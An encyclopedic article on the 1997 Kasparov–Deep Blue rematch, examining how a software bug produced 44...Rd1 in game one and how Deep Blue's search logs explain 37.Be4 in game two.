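# Kasparov's misreading of Deep Blue's moves in the 1997 rematch

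## The 1997 match and what chess computers were thought to be

IBM built the chess computer Deep Blue to play the world champion under tournament conditions. In May 1997, in New York, it beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, and became the first machine to win a six-game match against a reigning world champion.

The match led to a dispute over how to interpret Deep Blue's moves. In game two Deep Blue declined pawns that Kasparov expected any computer to take, and he suggested in public that a person might have chosen moves for it. Several accounts add that in game one a software fault produced a move that his camp took for the result of very deep calculation. That story is second-hand, and Kasparov denies that the move affected him. Both stories depend on what he believed a chess computer would do.

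### Format and results

The games took place between May 3 and May 11 on the 35th floor of the Equitable Center in Manhattan, while an audience of up to 500 followed them on screens in a ground-floor auditorium. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), a report on the match by two computer scientists, gives the prize fund as $1.1 million, with $700,000 for the winner. A win counted one point and a draw half a point for each side. The games were played at the speed of a serious tournament, about three minutes a move, which mattered because fast chess favours the machine. A computer first beat a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) in 1977, in a game with five minutes a side. Another 11 years passed before one did so at tournament speed, according to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) by Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips that gave Deep Blue most of its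 computing power.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* has the moves of all six games.

| Game | Date | White | Result | Moves | Score, Kasparov–Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 3 | Kasparov | Kasparov won | 45 | 1–0 |
| 2 | May 4 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 45 | 1–1 |
| 3 | May 6 | Kasparov | Draw | 48 | 1½–1½ |
| 4 | May 7 | Deep Blue | Draw | 56 | 2–2 |
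| 5 | May 10 | Kasparov | Draw | 49 | 2½–2½ |
| 6 | May 11 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 19 | 2½–3½ |

Schaeffer and Plaat recall that most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in the rematch. His rating stood at an all-time high of 2820, and he had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the opening game of that match, becoming the first world champion to lose to a computer under tournament conditions, but then won three games and drew two.

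Chess players write a move as its number, a letter for the piece and the square where the piece lands, so 37.Be4 is White's 37th move, bishop to e4, and 44...Rd1 is Black's 44th, rook to d1. An x marks a capture and a plus sign a check. Players count material in pawns, with a knight or bishop worth about three, a rook five and a queen nine. A master in a hopeless position usually resigns without waiting for checkmate. A losing player may still save half a point by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that forces a draw.

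### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue followed a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program plays through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, down to a fixed depth. Programmers measure this depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. At the end of each line of moves, an evaluation function gives the position a score, usually in hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means the computer stands about a pawn better. The program then works backwards from these scores. A position where the computer is to move takes the highest score among the positions that can follow it. A position where the opponent is to move takes the lowest, on the assumption that the opponent will pick whatever is worst for the computer. The program plays the move that ends up with the highest score. The line of best play for both sides that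 produces this score is called the principal variation.

By Hsu's figures, searching four plies deeper means examining about a thousand times as many positions. Programs save a great deal of work by dropping a bad move once they find one good reply to it, but a deep search still takes a lot of computation, so Deep Blue used powerful hardware. The 1997 machine had 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips, and it sustained about 200 million positions a second, or close to 40 billion for a single move. (These counts of processors and chips come from Hsu, the designer; Schaeffer and Plaat, writing just after the match, gave 32 and 512.) It searched about 12 plies deep in ordinary lines, or six moves by each side, and about 40 plies in forcing ones. Murray Campbell, who worked on the evaluation function, gave broader estimates in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017): 100 to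 200 million positions a second, and six to eight pairs of moves.

A program that always stopped at ply 12 could stop in the middle of an exchange, after one side has lost its queen but before it has recaptured. Programs therefore search beyond the regular depth, following captures, and in Deep Blue's case some checks, until one side has none left or its position is already good enough without another.

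The search also goes in rounds, each a ply deeper than the last. The early rounds take almost no time. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell estimated that the machine got most of the benefit in the first few seconds, while one extra ply at the end might take two minutes. His team considered having Deep Blue answer every move within five or ten seconds, to keep Kasparov at the board, but did not dare to try it.

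An invented position shows how one extra ply can change a program's choice of move. The program has White and can either take a pawn at the edge of the board with its knight or make a quiet rook move. At depth 10, the capture scores +90 and the rook move +15. The tenth ply in the line after the capture is a Black pawn move that attacks the knight. The search stops there, with White to move, and counts White a pawn ahead. At depth 11, the program has to try every White move in reply. The knight has no safe square, and whatever White plays, Black's next capture wins it. The capture's score drops from +90 to −210. Programmers call this a fail low, meaning that a deeper search shows the preferred move to be worse than the program had expected. The rook move still scores +15, so the program plays it. An onlooker without the scores would see only that the computer had left a free pawn alone.

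If Black's pawn move had come at ply 12 instead, neither search would have found it, and the knight would have taken the pawn. The program's search horizon is the depth beyond which it does not calculate consequences.

A fail low is a problem late in a search, because the program has just found that its preferred move is worse than it thought and has no tested replacement. Deep Blue allotted a set time to each move. If the search was in trouble when that time ran out, it took more, up to a final limit that saved time for the rest of the game. Its long pauses could therefore come from a falling score.

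Very little of Deep Blue's search was visible, even to the people who built the machine. Three weeks after the 1996 match, the team told Scientific American, in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, that Deep Blue printed only the principal line of its search because nobody could record and read 20 billion positions. Hsu added that the same program on the same hardware might play differently if run again from the same position, because of how its many processors shared the work.

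### What Kasparov expected of a computer

Schaeffer and Plaat report that during the match Kasparov kept repeating that he "knew" how computers played chess. Strong players commonly shared his view, which was based on real weaknesses in the programs. A program counts material precisely but judges the rest of the position roughly, so it tends to take material when it can. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu described a typical case in which a program that has given up material for attacking chances takes the material back and abandons the attack, because its evaluation function undervalues the danger to the enemy king.

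Programs were also thought to misjudge closed positions, in which locked pawns leave few captures and few open lines. Campbell, a strong amateur, used to seek such positions against computers. He said he might have 10, 15 or 20 moves to prepare an attack behind a wall of pawns. A 12-ply search in a quiet position covers only the first six of those moves by each side. A player could also bait the machine with material if the harm from taking it came too late for the search to find. Kasparov believed, according to Schaeffer and Plaat, that computers could not properly weigh material against positional gains, and in game one he gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn to reach a position that required this judgment. Hsu defined this anti-computer play as deliberately choosing moves that may not be the best, in the expectation that a computer will answer them badly.

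Kasparov had good reasons for his confidence. In 1984 David Levy, an International Master (one rank below grandmaster), beat Cray Blitz, one of the leading programs of the day, 4–0, although Hsu considered the two about equally strong. In 1989 Kasparov easily won a two-game match against Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor. His 1996 match against Deep Blue was level after four games, but he then found the machine's weak points and won the last two. Sadler's *Deep Blue rediscovered*, a grandmaster's introduction to the 1997 games, cites Kasparov's memoir, *Deep Thinking*, in which he admits that he made the dangerous mistake of giving his own play too much of the credit for those two wins.

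Commercial programs for home computers reinforced this view of chess computers. Fritz, the 1995 computer world champion, ran on the commentators' screen in New York, and when Kasparov wrote about game two shortly after the match, he compared Deep Blue with the world's other programs. By then these programs were a poor guide to Deep Blue. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that on the personal computers of 1997 they were "trivial opponents" for Deep Blue, so weak that his team stopped testing against them.

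Since the 1996 match in Philadelphia, Deep Blue had roughly doubled in speed and gained chess knowledge. Hsu had concluded from Levy's win and the end of that match that raw calculation was not enough and that an adaptable opponent would find any remaining gaps in the machine's knowledge. He therefore put as much chess knowledge as he could onto the new chip and made the weight of each positional feature adjustable from software. Campbell estimated that the chip could recognise a few thousand patterns in 1996 and perhaps 8,000 in 1997. In their technical paper on the machine, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list a complex evaluation function among the causes of its success, along with the chips and the parallel hardware.

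Beginners' books tell players to put rooks on an open file, a column without pawns. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who worked with the team, pointed out that it can be better to line the rooks up behind a pawn and keep the option of opening the file later. The team had not seen this idea in chess books. They built it into the hardware as a bonus in the score, and Hsu remembered the effect as very large. A program with that bonus can build up pressure in a closed position without any plan, because the moves that do so score higher.

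These accounts come from Deep Blue's builders, who may overstate their progress. But Schaeffer and Plaat, who were not on the team, also judged the machine's errors in game one to be less serious than those of 1996, though it still made moves the commentators laughed at. Kasparov's model was therefore outdated but still of some use. Campbell said in 2005 that he too would have advised Kasparov to keep the position closed and avoid tactics, but he warned against building a model of the machine itself. He said human players discard most moves without examining them because they make no sense. This works very well but leaves small gaps, and a program, which has no such filter, sometimes finds a move that humans would miss. By the end, the team had learned that Deep Blue's strange moves were almost always good and seldom caused by bugs.

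### What he could not see

Kasparov had almost nothing to study before facing Deep Blue, whereas a human challenger for the world title normally has years of published games. IBM's team prepared in secret after the Philadelphia match. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, toured the country playing exhibition games, but outsiders knew only that the new machine had a redesigned chip and that Benjamin had been working on it full-time since August 1996. IBM, by contrast, had a database of grandmaster games, and Campbell took it for granted that the team would prepare for the openings Kasparov usually played.

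Benjamin's job was to find weaknesses before Kasparov did. He played Deep Blue daily, taking moves back until he steered it into an error. He also read the lines of play it printed while calculating and reported any odd move, even one that appeared only briefly. Grandmasters also helped choose the openings for Deep Blue's library.

The rules also let IBM alter the program between games, and *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's own website, treats this as part of the format. Campbell told Scientific American that the team left the program alone during the 1996 match because they had no time to test a change properly. In 1997, Hsu writes, they changed the weights of positional features between games. A weakness that Kasparov found in one game might therefore be gone by the next, and a move that puzzled him might come from settings introduced since the previous game.

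All of that was legal. Kasparov went on to allege human intervention, meaning that a person chose or altered a move during a game. Both sides had left the operators only one decision, whether to accept a draw, because the program would otherwise play on for hours in positions that any grandmaster knows to be drawn. There had already been some friction over the operators during the 1996 match, when programming errors crashed the machine and the team restarted it a couple of times without having fully warned Kasparov that this could happen. Campbell recalled that Kasparov took it badly until the team explained.

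## Game one: the rook move caused by a software fault

A software fault produced Deep Blue's last move in game one, 44...Rd1, when its position was already lost.

### The position after White's 44th move

The Independent's *Chess* (1997), a newspaper column written during the match, called Kasparov's opening "an anti-computer special" that kept the two sides' pieces apart. Kasparov said afterwards, with some pride, that he had won without sending anything more valuable than a pawn into Deep Blue's half of the board. Raymond Keene (1997), in *Oblueterated*, another column from that week, blamed the machine's troubles on a series of unwise pawn advances. Those advances won Deep Blue a rook for a bishop and a pawn, but they left Kasparov with pawns that Deep Blue could not stop.

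After 44.f6, White had a rook, a bishop and five pawns against two rooks and four pawns. By the usual count, Deep Blue was ahead by 14 points to 13. But White had pawns side by side on f6 and g6, each two squares from becoming a queen. The bishop and rook each guarded one of them. Black's king stood next to the g-pawn but could not take it.

The best practical try was 44...Rf5. It would have put White's king in check, forcing White to respond before pushing a pawn, and attacked the pawn on f6. White would still have been winning, but Kasparov would have had to work longer. Murray Campbell told the radio reporter Stephanie Foo, in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014), that any chess expert in the audience could see Deep Blue was going to lose in the long run.

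Deep Blue instead moved the same rook to d1, where it gave no check and attacked neither pawn. Kasparov played 45.g7. The pawn was now one step from becoming a queen, and its neighbour on f6 protected it from Black's king. Black's other rook, on e8, still covered the square where the pawn would land. But White could push the second pawn to f7, where it would attack that rook whether the rook stayed on e8 or moved to g8 to block. Deep Blue's team resigned.

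### What went wrong in the program

In his memoir, *Behind Deep Blue* (2002), Feng-hsiung Hsu wrote that a software bug made Deep Blue play 44...Rd1 instead of 44...Rf5, which would have prolonged the game. The search presumably had 44...Rf5 as the first move of its principal variation. Readers of a computer-chess forum later compared the relevant passages of the memoir in a thread called *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*

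The team had seen this bug before the rematch, when the smaller Deep Blue Junior played a training match against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. In the first game it built up a promising position and then gave up a pawn "for no apparent chess reason". Hsu traced that mistake to the program's time control, which decides how long to search before moving. Deep Blue Junior still won the match by 1½ to ½, but the bug was still in the program when it played Kasparov. Joe Hoane, the team's programmer, fixed it late on the night after game one, by which time, Hsu wrote, it had troubled them for over a month.

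Campbell's account, given to Foo 17 years after the match, agrees with Hsu's. He said the machine was working out how to hold on for as long as it could, but "at the last second, it switched to a completely different move". Both men worked on the machine, so their accounts are not independent, and neither spoke at the time. But they had little reason to invent a story in which their program failed in public because of a bug they already knew about.

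Most people know a different version. The statistician Nate Silver interviewed Campbell for his book about prediction, *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), and the press picked up the anecdote. A news summary on MacSurfer (2012) said the machine was "unable to pick a strategic move" and resorted to a "fall-back mechanism: choosing a play at random". *Man vs Machine*, on Kasparov's website, likewise describes a "fail-safe" for when Deep Blue could not determine a desirable move. Both accounts imply that someone designed the program to guess when it was stuck.

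It is very unlikely that Deep Blue was unable to choose a move. The program searches in rounds, so it has a highest-scoring move almost at once. Later rounds may change its choice, and every move may score badly, but at least one always has the top score. The Christiansen game also counts against this explanation, because the bug struck there in a promising position, where the program should have had good moves to choose from. Hsu and Campbell both call the bad moves random, but they seem to mean only that nothing in the chess position accounted for them.

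The popular version misled at least one expert. Robert Hyatt, a computer scientist who wrote the chess program Cray Blitz and had proofread Hsu's manuscript, at first dismissed the story as nonsense, asking who would program a chess engine to choose a random move. Another participant in the discussion replied that a bug could have the same effect without any routine for picking moves at random. When a third participant quoted Hsu's pages, Hyatt accepted that the bug was real but still thought it silly to explain the match by it. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* is closer to Hsu's account, because in its version a glitch kept the computer from selecting a move it had analysed.

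Some reporters also placed the bug in the wrong game. In a 2012 article for Wired, Klint Finley wrote that people disagreed on whether the faulty move came late in game one or early in game two. He illustrated it with grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise for a refined move "of defending while ahead". Deep Blue was losing when it played 44...Rd1, so Seirawan must have meant another move. By Hsu's account, Hoane fixed the fault before game two, so it cannot explain any of Deep Blue's moves in that game.

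### The night after the game

Kasparov's team reportedly went over the game that night and asked why a computer would make the move instead of choosing the longer defence. It concluded that Deep Blue had looked many moves ahead and found that every alternative also lost. The story is attributed to Hsu, Silver and Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser.

Of the three, only Friedel was in Kasparov's camp. Schaeffer and Plaat name two members of the team in New York, Friedel and the grandmaster Yuri Dokhoian, and either could have seen what happened that night. Hsu worked on Deep Blue, so he can only have heard about it, and his book came out five years later. Silver had no part in the match and wrote 15 years after it. According to Foo, Campbell had also heard second-hand that Kasparov's team stayed up trying to find the logic behind the move.

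Silver also gives the strongest wording. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston quotes his claim that the move convinced Kasparov that "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence". The same phrase appears in *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, but the page credits Silver for it, so it adds no new testimony. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (2014) records that Friedel recommended Silver's 17-minute film about the match to readers of the chess site ChessBase, but his recommendation doesn't confirm what anyone concluded on the night of May 3.

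Reports from the time offer little support for the story. Schaeffer and Plaat describe game one at some length without mentioning 44...Rd1, and the column in The Independent prints the move without comment. Spectators had little reason to discuss it, because Deep Blue was losing anyway and the move only shortened the game. Kasparov came down to the auditorium afterwards in high spirits. He has since denied, through his aide Mig Greengard, that the move affected him or his later play, but that denial leaves open whether he and his helpers spent an evening studying it.

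Kasparov's team probably looked through the game that night, as professionals routinely do. What they concluded is less certain, as is whether Kasparov believed it or only heard one of his helpers suggest it. Several people have repeated the story, but their accounts all depend on what one or two people in the room remembered.

### Why a deep search seemed a reasonable explanation

The conclusion, if Kasparov's camp did reach it, would have required Deep Blue to look very far ahead. According to a passage from Silver's book, quoted in the blog post *Computers and Predictions* (2017), Kasparov believed during game two that the computer "could think twenty moves ahead". Twenty moves by each side is 40 plies. Deep Blue searched ordinary lines to about 12 plies in roughly three minutes per move. By Hsu's rule that four more plies multiply the work by about a thousand, searching every line to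 40 plies would take 10²¹ times as long, or around six million billion years.

But Deep Blue did reach about 40 plies in forcing lines, where checks and captures leave each side few sensible replies. Such lines seemed like they might matter at the end of game one, because few pieces were left, White had pawns about to become queens, and Black's king was exposed. Black had 25 legal moves, and many of them lost quickly. An outsider who knew that the machine could search some lines very deeply, but not which ones, could not easily rule out that it had followed 44...Rf5 to a forced checkmate.

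One difficulty with this explanation is that chess programs generally score a later checkmate above an earlier one, so a program that finds all its moves losing should choose the one that holds out longest. To a human player, that was 44...Rf5. But players resign when a position is hopeless, which may be many moves before checkmate, and a move that gives up material at once can in principle delay checkmate for longer than one that looks more resistant. So 44...Rd1 might conceivably have been the longest defence, if the machine had found a fast enough mate after 44...Rf5.

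If every move loses, an observer cannot tell from a bad move alone whether the program calculated to the end or played a move that did not come from its calculation. The program's score, search depth and expected line of play would help. Kasparov's side had only the list of moves, while the Deep Blue team had this output and also remembered the Christiansen game.

Even the machine's builders had often made the opposite mistake. Campbell recalled in his Computer History Museum interview that many moves upset the team, who assumed they were bugs but found after a deep investigation that any other move would have lost or made the program's position significantly worse. Someone with that experience would have good grounds to look for a hidden reason behind 44...Rd1 before blaming the software.

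He also explained why bugs rarely showed in the machine's play. The code could contain "the most horrendous errors you can imagine", and the machine would still play reasonable chess, because the search kept choosing moves that did well on material and the other features it measured. A wrong value for a positional feature might make its play slightly worse, but the search would still keep it from giving up a rook. Judging by Campbell's description of a switch at the last second, the search could not prevent the time-control fault because the fault replaced the move after the search had finished. Unlike the errors that crashed the machine in 1996, this one also left no outward sign, because the clock kept running and the operator played a legal move.

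Hyatt, who had written chess programs for decades, had considered the same inference. Someone arguing with him in the forum thread pointed out that, before he accepted that a bug caused the move, he had suggested that 44...Rd1 might have been the best move Deep Blue could see, which would have required an extremely deep search. If he could think this was possible years later, with no match to prepare for, Kasparov's helpers could well have thought so overnight.

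Other observers also credited Deep Blue with foresight in that game. The Independent's columnist wondered whether it had "already seen the idea" of a sequence that began with a bishop retreat on move 25 and ended with a pawn advance on move 29. But Schaeffer and Plaat report that Deep Blue could have drawn the game after the queens came off the board, ten moves before the rook went to d1, if it had searched a few plies deeper.

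## Game two: the pawns Deep Blue declined and the draw Kasparov missed

Kasparov resigned game two on May 4 with as many pieces and pawns as Deep Blue. Arguments about the game concern three of the machine's moves. Kasparov and many onlookers expected a computer to go after pawns with its queen at move 36 or 37, but Deep Blue played 36.axb5 and 37.Be4. Then, in a position that looked won, it played 45.Ra6, a mistake that probably allowed a draw, which Kasparov also missed.

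### How the position arose

Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, who describe the game from inside Kasparov's camp in *A new era*, write that he decided beforehand to let Deep Blue play the Ruy Lopez, one of the most heavily studied openings, and to answer with a rare variation that would not be in its opening library. Schaeffer and Plaat thought this a good choice at first, because it led to a closed position, the kind Deep Blue was supposed to play badly.

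By move 25 Deep Blue had put both rooks on the a-file behind its own pawn on a4. That pawn could capture Black's pawn on b5 and open the file at any time, but it stayed on a4 for the next ten moves. The Independent's columnist noted that experienced human players know this plan and credited the machine with working it out from first principles. But people had supplied some of those principles, including the bonus Benjamin had suggested for rooks lined up behind a pawn. According to a participant in the forum thread where Hyatt argued about the bug, Hsu's memoir discusses the potential open file among the disputed changes to the program after game one.

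At move 26 Deep Blue also pushed a pawn on the other side of the board, 26.f4. The grandmaster John Nunn, in notes for a chess database, called the move stunning for a computer. For each round of the search, the log for this move, like the later ones, lists the depth in plies, the leading move, its score in hundredths of a pawn from Deep Blue's side, and the seconds elapsed.

At depths 8 and 9, 26.f4 led with a score of 43. At depth 10 it slipped to 41, and the program switched first to a king move at 42 and then to the bishop move 26.Bd1 at 45. At depth 11 the bishop move dropped to 43, 26.f4 returned at 46, and time ran out after 234 seconds. The ChessBase writer Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, who reproduces this log, writes that Deep Blue never considered anything else. His own excerpt contradicts him, because the machine would have played 26.Bd1 if it had stopped one round earlier.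 Komodo 8, the much stronger commercial engine he used for comparison, also preferred 26.Bd1. (Albert Silver is not the Nate Silver who popularised the story about game one.)

Between moves 33 and 35 the players exchanged two pairs of minor pieces (knights and bishops). Each side still had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and seven pawns. White's bishop moved on the light squares and Black's on the dark ones, so neither could attack or block the other. Black's bishop stood on d6, shut in behind Black's own pawn on e5.

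### The pawns on offer at move 36

White's obvious move was 36.Qb6, which would attack the bishop on d6 and the pawn on a6 while White's a-pawn was already attacking b5. The Independent reported that the grandmasters watching predicted 36.Qb6 Rd8 37.axb5 Rab8. In that line, Black's first rook move protects the bishop, White takes a pawn, and Black's other rook attacks the queen.

Nunn continues the line two moves further, to 38.Qxa6 e4. White is then two pawns ahead, but the advance of Black's e-pawn has opened the diagonal from Black's bishop to h2, next to White's king. Black's queen can come to e5, in front of the bishop on that diagonal, and the pawn may go on to e3. White's queen, on a6, is far from the king it should be defending. Nunn thought this gave Black considerable counterplay and that 36.Qb6 was therefore wrong.

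Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, treats the weak pawns as deliberate bait for a materialistic program. This is plausible, because Kasparov had played for a similar position in game one. But Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, who were closer to him, describe a waiting defence and don't mention a trap. Kasparov may simply have had weak pawns and hoped to get something in return for them.

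Deep Blue exchanged pawns with 36.axb5 axb5 and then played 37.Be4. The bishop on e4 blocks Black's e-pawn, which keeps the diagonal closed and stops Black's queen from reaching e5. The move wins no material, but it takes away Black's only active plan and leaves White free to bring the queen and rooks in along the a-file.

Deep Blue seems to have searched longer than usual on move 36. Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, read IBM's published logs and put the time at almost seven minutes, with the caution "if I understand them". Deep Blue took extra time when its search was in trouble, so a search that long suggests that a move it had preferred earlier had begun to score lower. Judging by what happened one move later, that move was probably 36.Qb6.

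Mader mainly wanted to know whether other programs would find 36.axb5. Nunn had reported in 1997 that most of them, including Fritz and Hiarcs, quickly went for the pawns. In 2006 Mader gave Fritz 9 about 21 hours on the position and Deep Shredder 9 about 47. Both still chose 36.Qb6, with Shredder ranking 36.axb5 second and Fritz ranking it fourth. By then Fritz had examined about 75 billion positions and Shredder 66 billion, while Mader estimated that Deep Blue had examined 55 billion. Mader found it odd that newer programs with better evaluation functions chose a different move after the same amount of searching.

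In those printouts, both programs continued to prefer 36.Qb6, which attacked a second pawn, but after deeper search neither rated that pawn as worth taking. Fritz's score for the move fell from two pawns at depth 15 to just over one at depth 20. Its expected line at that depth was 36.Qb6 Qe7 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qf2 axb5 39.Be4, in which the queen returns to f2 without taking the second pawn, Black regains the first, and White's bishop lands on e4. This is almost the position Deep Blue reached by playing 36.axb5 at once. Shredder's line included 38.Qxa6 for much longer, but in its last round, after 47 hours, it too gave the pawn back, and its score had dropped to about half a pawn.

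By 2015 the move itself was no longer disputed. Albert Silver found that the leading engines of that year, Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8, all chose 36.axb5. Komodo took a little over two minutes, searched fewer than 700 million positions and scored the move at 0.84 pawns. But Komodo's analysis contradicted Nunn's view that 36.Qb6 was wrong. White could answer 36...Rd8 with 37.Be4 and keep a strong advantage, about as large as after 36.axb5. Even after 37.axb5 Rab8, White was winning with 38.Qc6, which offers to exchange queens. Black then recaptures on b5 and the number of pawns is level again. Only 38.Qxa6 gave Black counterplay.

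Deep Blue therefore had more than one good option at move 36, and Kasparov's bait would have worked only if Deep Blue had kept taking pawns for two more moves.

### What the log shows at move 37

After 36...axb5, each side had six pawns. White could still play Qb6, which would now attack the bishop on d6 and the pawn on b5. According to Hyatt, Kasparov claimed that 37.Qb6 won a pawn and that any computer would play it.

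Hyatt posted Deep Blue's log for this move. The table puts its expected lines into ordinary notation.

| Depth | Leading move | Score | Seconds elapsed | Start of the expected line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 37.Qb6 | 53 | 9 | 37.Qb6 Rxa2 38.Rxa2 Bc7 39.Qe6+ Kh8 40.Be4 |
| 10 | 37.Qb6 | 55 | 33 | 37.Qb6 Rxa2 38.Rxa2 Bc7 39.Qe6+ Kh8 40.Be4 |
| 11 | 37.Qb6, then 37.Be4 | 32, then 37 | 182 | 37.Be4 Rcb8 38.g3 Qd8 39.R2a6 Rxa6 40.Rxa6 Bc7 |
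| 12 (unfinished) | 37.Be4 | 37 | 199 | 37.Be4 Rcb8 38.g3 Qd8 39.Kg2 Rxa2 40.Rxa2 Bc7 |

For the first half-minute, Deep Blue's search ranked the move Kasparov expected first. At depth 11 that move's score fell from 55 to 32. The program then searched the rest of White's 37 legal moves, and 37.Be4, about the ninth it tried, scored 37. No later move beat that. Time ran out during the next round of the search, and the program played 37.Be4.

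The log does not include the reply that spoiled 37.Qb6, but Hyatt's own program, Crafty, probably shows what it was. Crafty's main line was at first 37.Qb6 Rxa2 38.Rxa2 Bc7, much like Deep Blue's, with White winning the b5 pawn some moves later and a score of more than a pawn. After six seconds the score began to fall, because Black does better with 38...Ra8, which offers to exchange the remaining rooks. Soon afterwards Black offers to exchange queens as well. The score settled at 0.51, and at 29 seconds Crafty switched to 37.Be4, which it scored at 0.70. Hyatt saw "nothing odd" in Deep Blue's behaviour. He thought Kasparov had made a tactical error about 37.Qb6 and blamed his surprise on the machine.

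### Did the machine refuse material?

In an article published after the match, Kasparov wrote that the machine "refused to move to a position that had a decisive short-term advantage". The log for move 37 does not fit that description. In the lines Deep Blue expected at depths 9 and 10, White's queen goes to b6 and gives check on e6, but White takes no pawns, and the only exchange is one pair of rooks. The scores of 53 and 55 therefore came from the placement of the pieces, not from extra material. In both lines White's bishop goes to e4 anyway, three moves later than in the game.

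The advantage that Deep Blue gave up was also small. When it switched moves, the two scores were 32 and 37, a difference of one twentieth of a pawn. Schaeffer and Plaat explain the choice differently. They write that Deep Blue found that the queen move won material but gave Kasparov compensation, and that 37.Be4 kept the material gains without the positional concessions. The log supports the fail low in their account, but the material gain fits move 36 better, when two pawns really were on offer. They may have confused the two moves.

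Hyatt says that no positional moves were involved, only tactics. He is right about why the program rejected 37.Qb6, since a program finds 38...Ra8 by calculation. But calculation does not explain why it then chose 37.Be4. At depth 11, the expected line after 37.Be4 ends with a white rook taking a pawn on f6, but by depth 12 that capture had disappeared and the score was still 37. The program valued a position with level material at about a third of a pawn because of the weights in its evaluation function, which people had spent a year adjusting.

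The case that Deep Blue declined material is stronger at move 36, where it passed over a line that would have won two pawns. But the move it chose was a capture, and analysis with later engines suggests that a deep enough search can stop favoring the second pawn without any sense of danger, because the score for taking it falls.

### How long Deep Blue thought

Schaeffer and Plaat add that Deep Blue spent roughly 15 minutes on 37.Be4, five times its normal allowance, and changed its preferred move many times during the search. This would make the move look exceptional, but the log records 199 seconds and only one change of preferred move.

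Some of those 199 seconds may not have come off Deep Blue's clock. The log of the eleventh round contains the typed letters "ab", which look like the operator entering Kasparov's capture on b5. In the logs of other moves, similar entries match the move Kasparov had just played. If "ab" does record his capture, Deep Blue started working on the position while he was still thinking.

Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich also remember a 15-minute pause, but they put it two moves earlier, before 35.Bxd6. They say Deep Blue had taken three or four minutes over every move until then, and that the pause was one reason Kasparov's helpers became suspicious that evening.

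The clock figures in the logs fit their version. Deep Blue had 85 minutes 39 seconds left to reach move 40 after move 26, and 37 minutes 56 seconds after move 37, so it used just under 48 minutes on those eleven moves. With 15 minutes for move 35, seven for move 36 and a little over three for move 37, about 22 minutes remain for the other eight, or just under three minutes each. That is slightly faster than the pace Kasparov's camp remembered. If Deep Blue had also spent 15 minutes on move 37, it would have had to play those eight moves in about 80 seconds each.

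Deep Blue's long think most likely came at move 35, and people later attached it to 37.Be4, the move everyone was talking about. The evidence for this comes partly from logs that IBM released only in 2000, a delay that fed the charge of human help. But Kasparov's own side placed the pause at move 35, and it had no reason to make 37.Be4 look routine.

### Later engines on 37.Be4

Kasparov wrote shortly after the match that no other program in the world could evaluate the position correctly. At least one program of the time probably could, given enough time. In 2021 a programmer writing a book on neural networks in chess ran Rebel 8.0, a commercial program from 1996, on the position for an hour in software that imitates an old PC. Rebel chose 37.Be4. He reported the test in *Deep Blue*, the forum thread that also contains Corbit's analyses, and admitted that he did not know how many hours the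 same search would have taken on a 1996 computer. Fritz 5.32, another old program, did not find the move. The tester suspected that Kasparov's idea of how computers play came largely from Fritz, which was notorious for grabbing pawns and was made by ChessBase, a company Kasparov had worked with.

Kasparov made a similar point in his 2017 memoir, *Deep Thinking*. He wrote that ordinary commercial engines could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves within five years, and that the engine on his laptop "slightly favors" 37.Be4 in less than ten seconds.

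Stockfish 14.1, from 2021, favours 37.Be4 by much more. Another member of the same forum published its scores, which were 2.28 pawns for 37.Be4, 0.64 for 37.Qb6 and zero for every other move it listed. Scores from different programs are not on a common scale, but the gap between the two moves grows with the strength of the engine, from 0.05 in Deep Blue's log to 0.19 in Crafty's output and 1.64 in Stockfish's. Deep Blue picked the right move by such a narrow margin that with slightly different weights it might have played 37.Qb6, which would have surprised nobody.

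The queen move 37.Qb6 might also have won. Corbit let an engine called Rybka 3 run for 50 hours on an ending that can arise from it, in which the players have exchanged everything but the bishops and pawns. In the first seconds Rybka gave White an advantage of about a third of a pawn. After a minute and a half it found a move, again bishop to e4, that raised the score to 1.42, and by the end the score was 3.50. But Black can avoid that ending, as Stockfish's line does.

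In *Hi... I'm working on engine research*, Munn annotated the whole game with an experimental engine at ten million positions a move. The engine rated Deep Blue's performance lower than Stockfish did. Munn attributed the difference to the experimental engine giving more weight to the coordination and flexibility of the pieces. His assessment is of the game as a whole and does not single out move 37.

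### The final position and the draw

The exchange 37...Rxa2 38.Qxa2 left each side with one rook, and Nunn already considered Black lost. Black needed its bishop on d6 to stop White's d-pawn and could not also defend b5. White had plenty of time, and by move 43 its rook was on a8 and its queen on c6. Kasparov checked with 43...Qb6+, Deep Blue moved its king to f1, and Kasparov attacked the white rook with 44...Rb8. Deep Blue moved the rook to a6, attacking his queen, and Kasparov resigned.

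Deep Blue's score for 45.Ra6 held steady at 158 at depth 10, 156 at depth 11 and 162 at depth 12, where the search stopped after 192 seconds. The log shows no fail low and no switch to another move. In the predicted line, Kasparov exchanged queens on c6. White would recapture with a pawn, which would then stand two squares from queening, and the white rook would go through a7 and b7 to win the pawn on b5. Deep Blue had more than 75 minutes for its next 15 moves, enough to search longer, but its time control did not extend the search because the score was steady.

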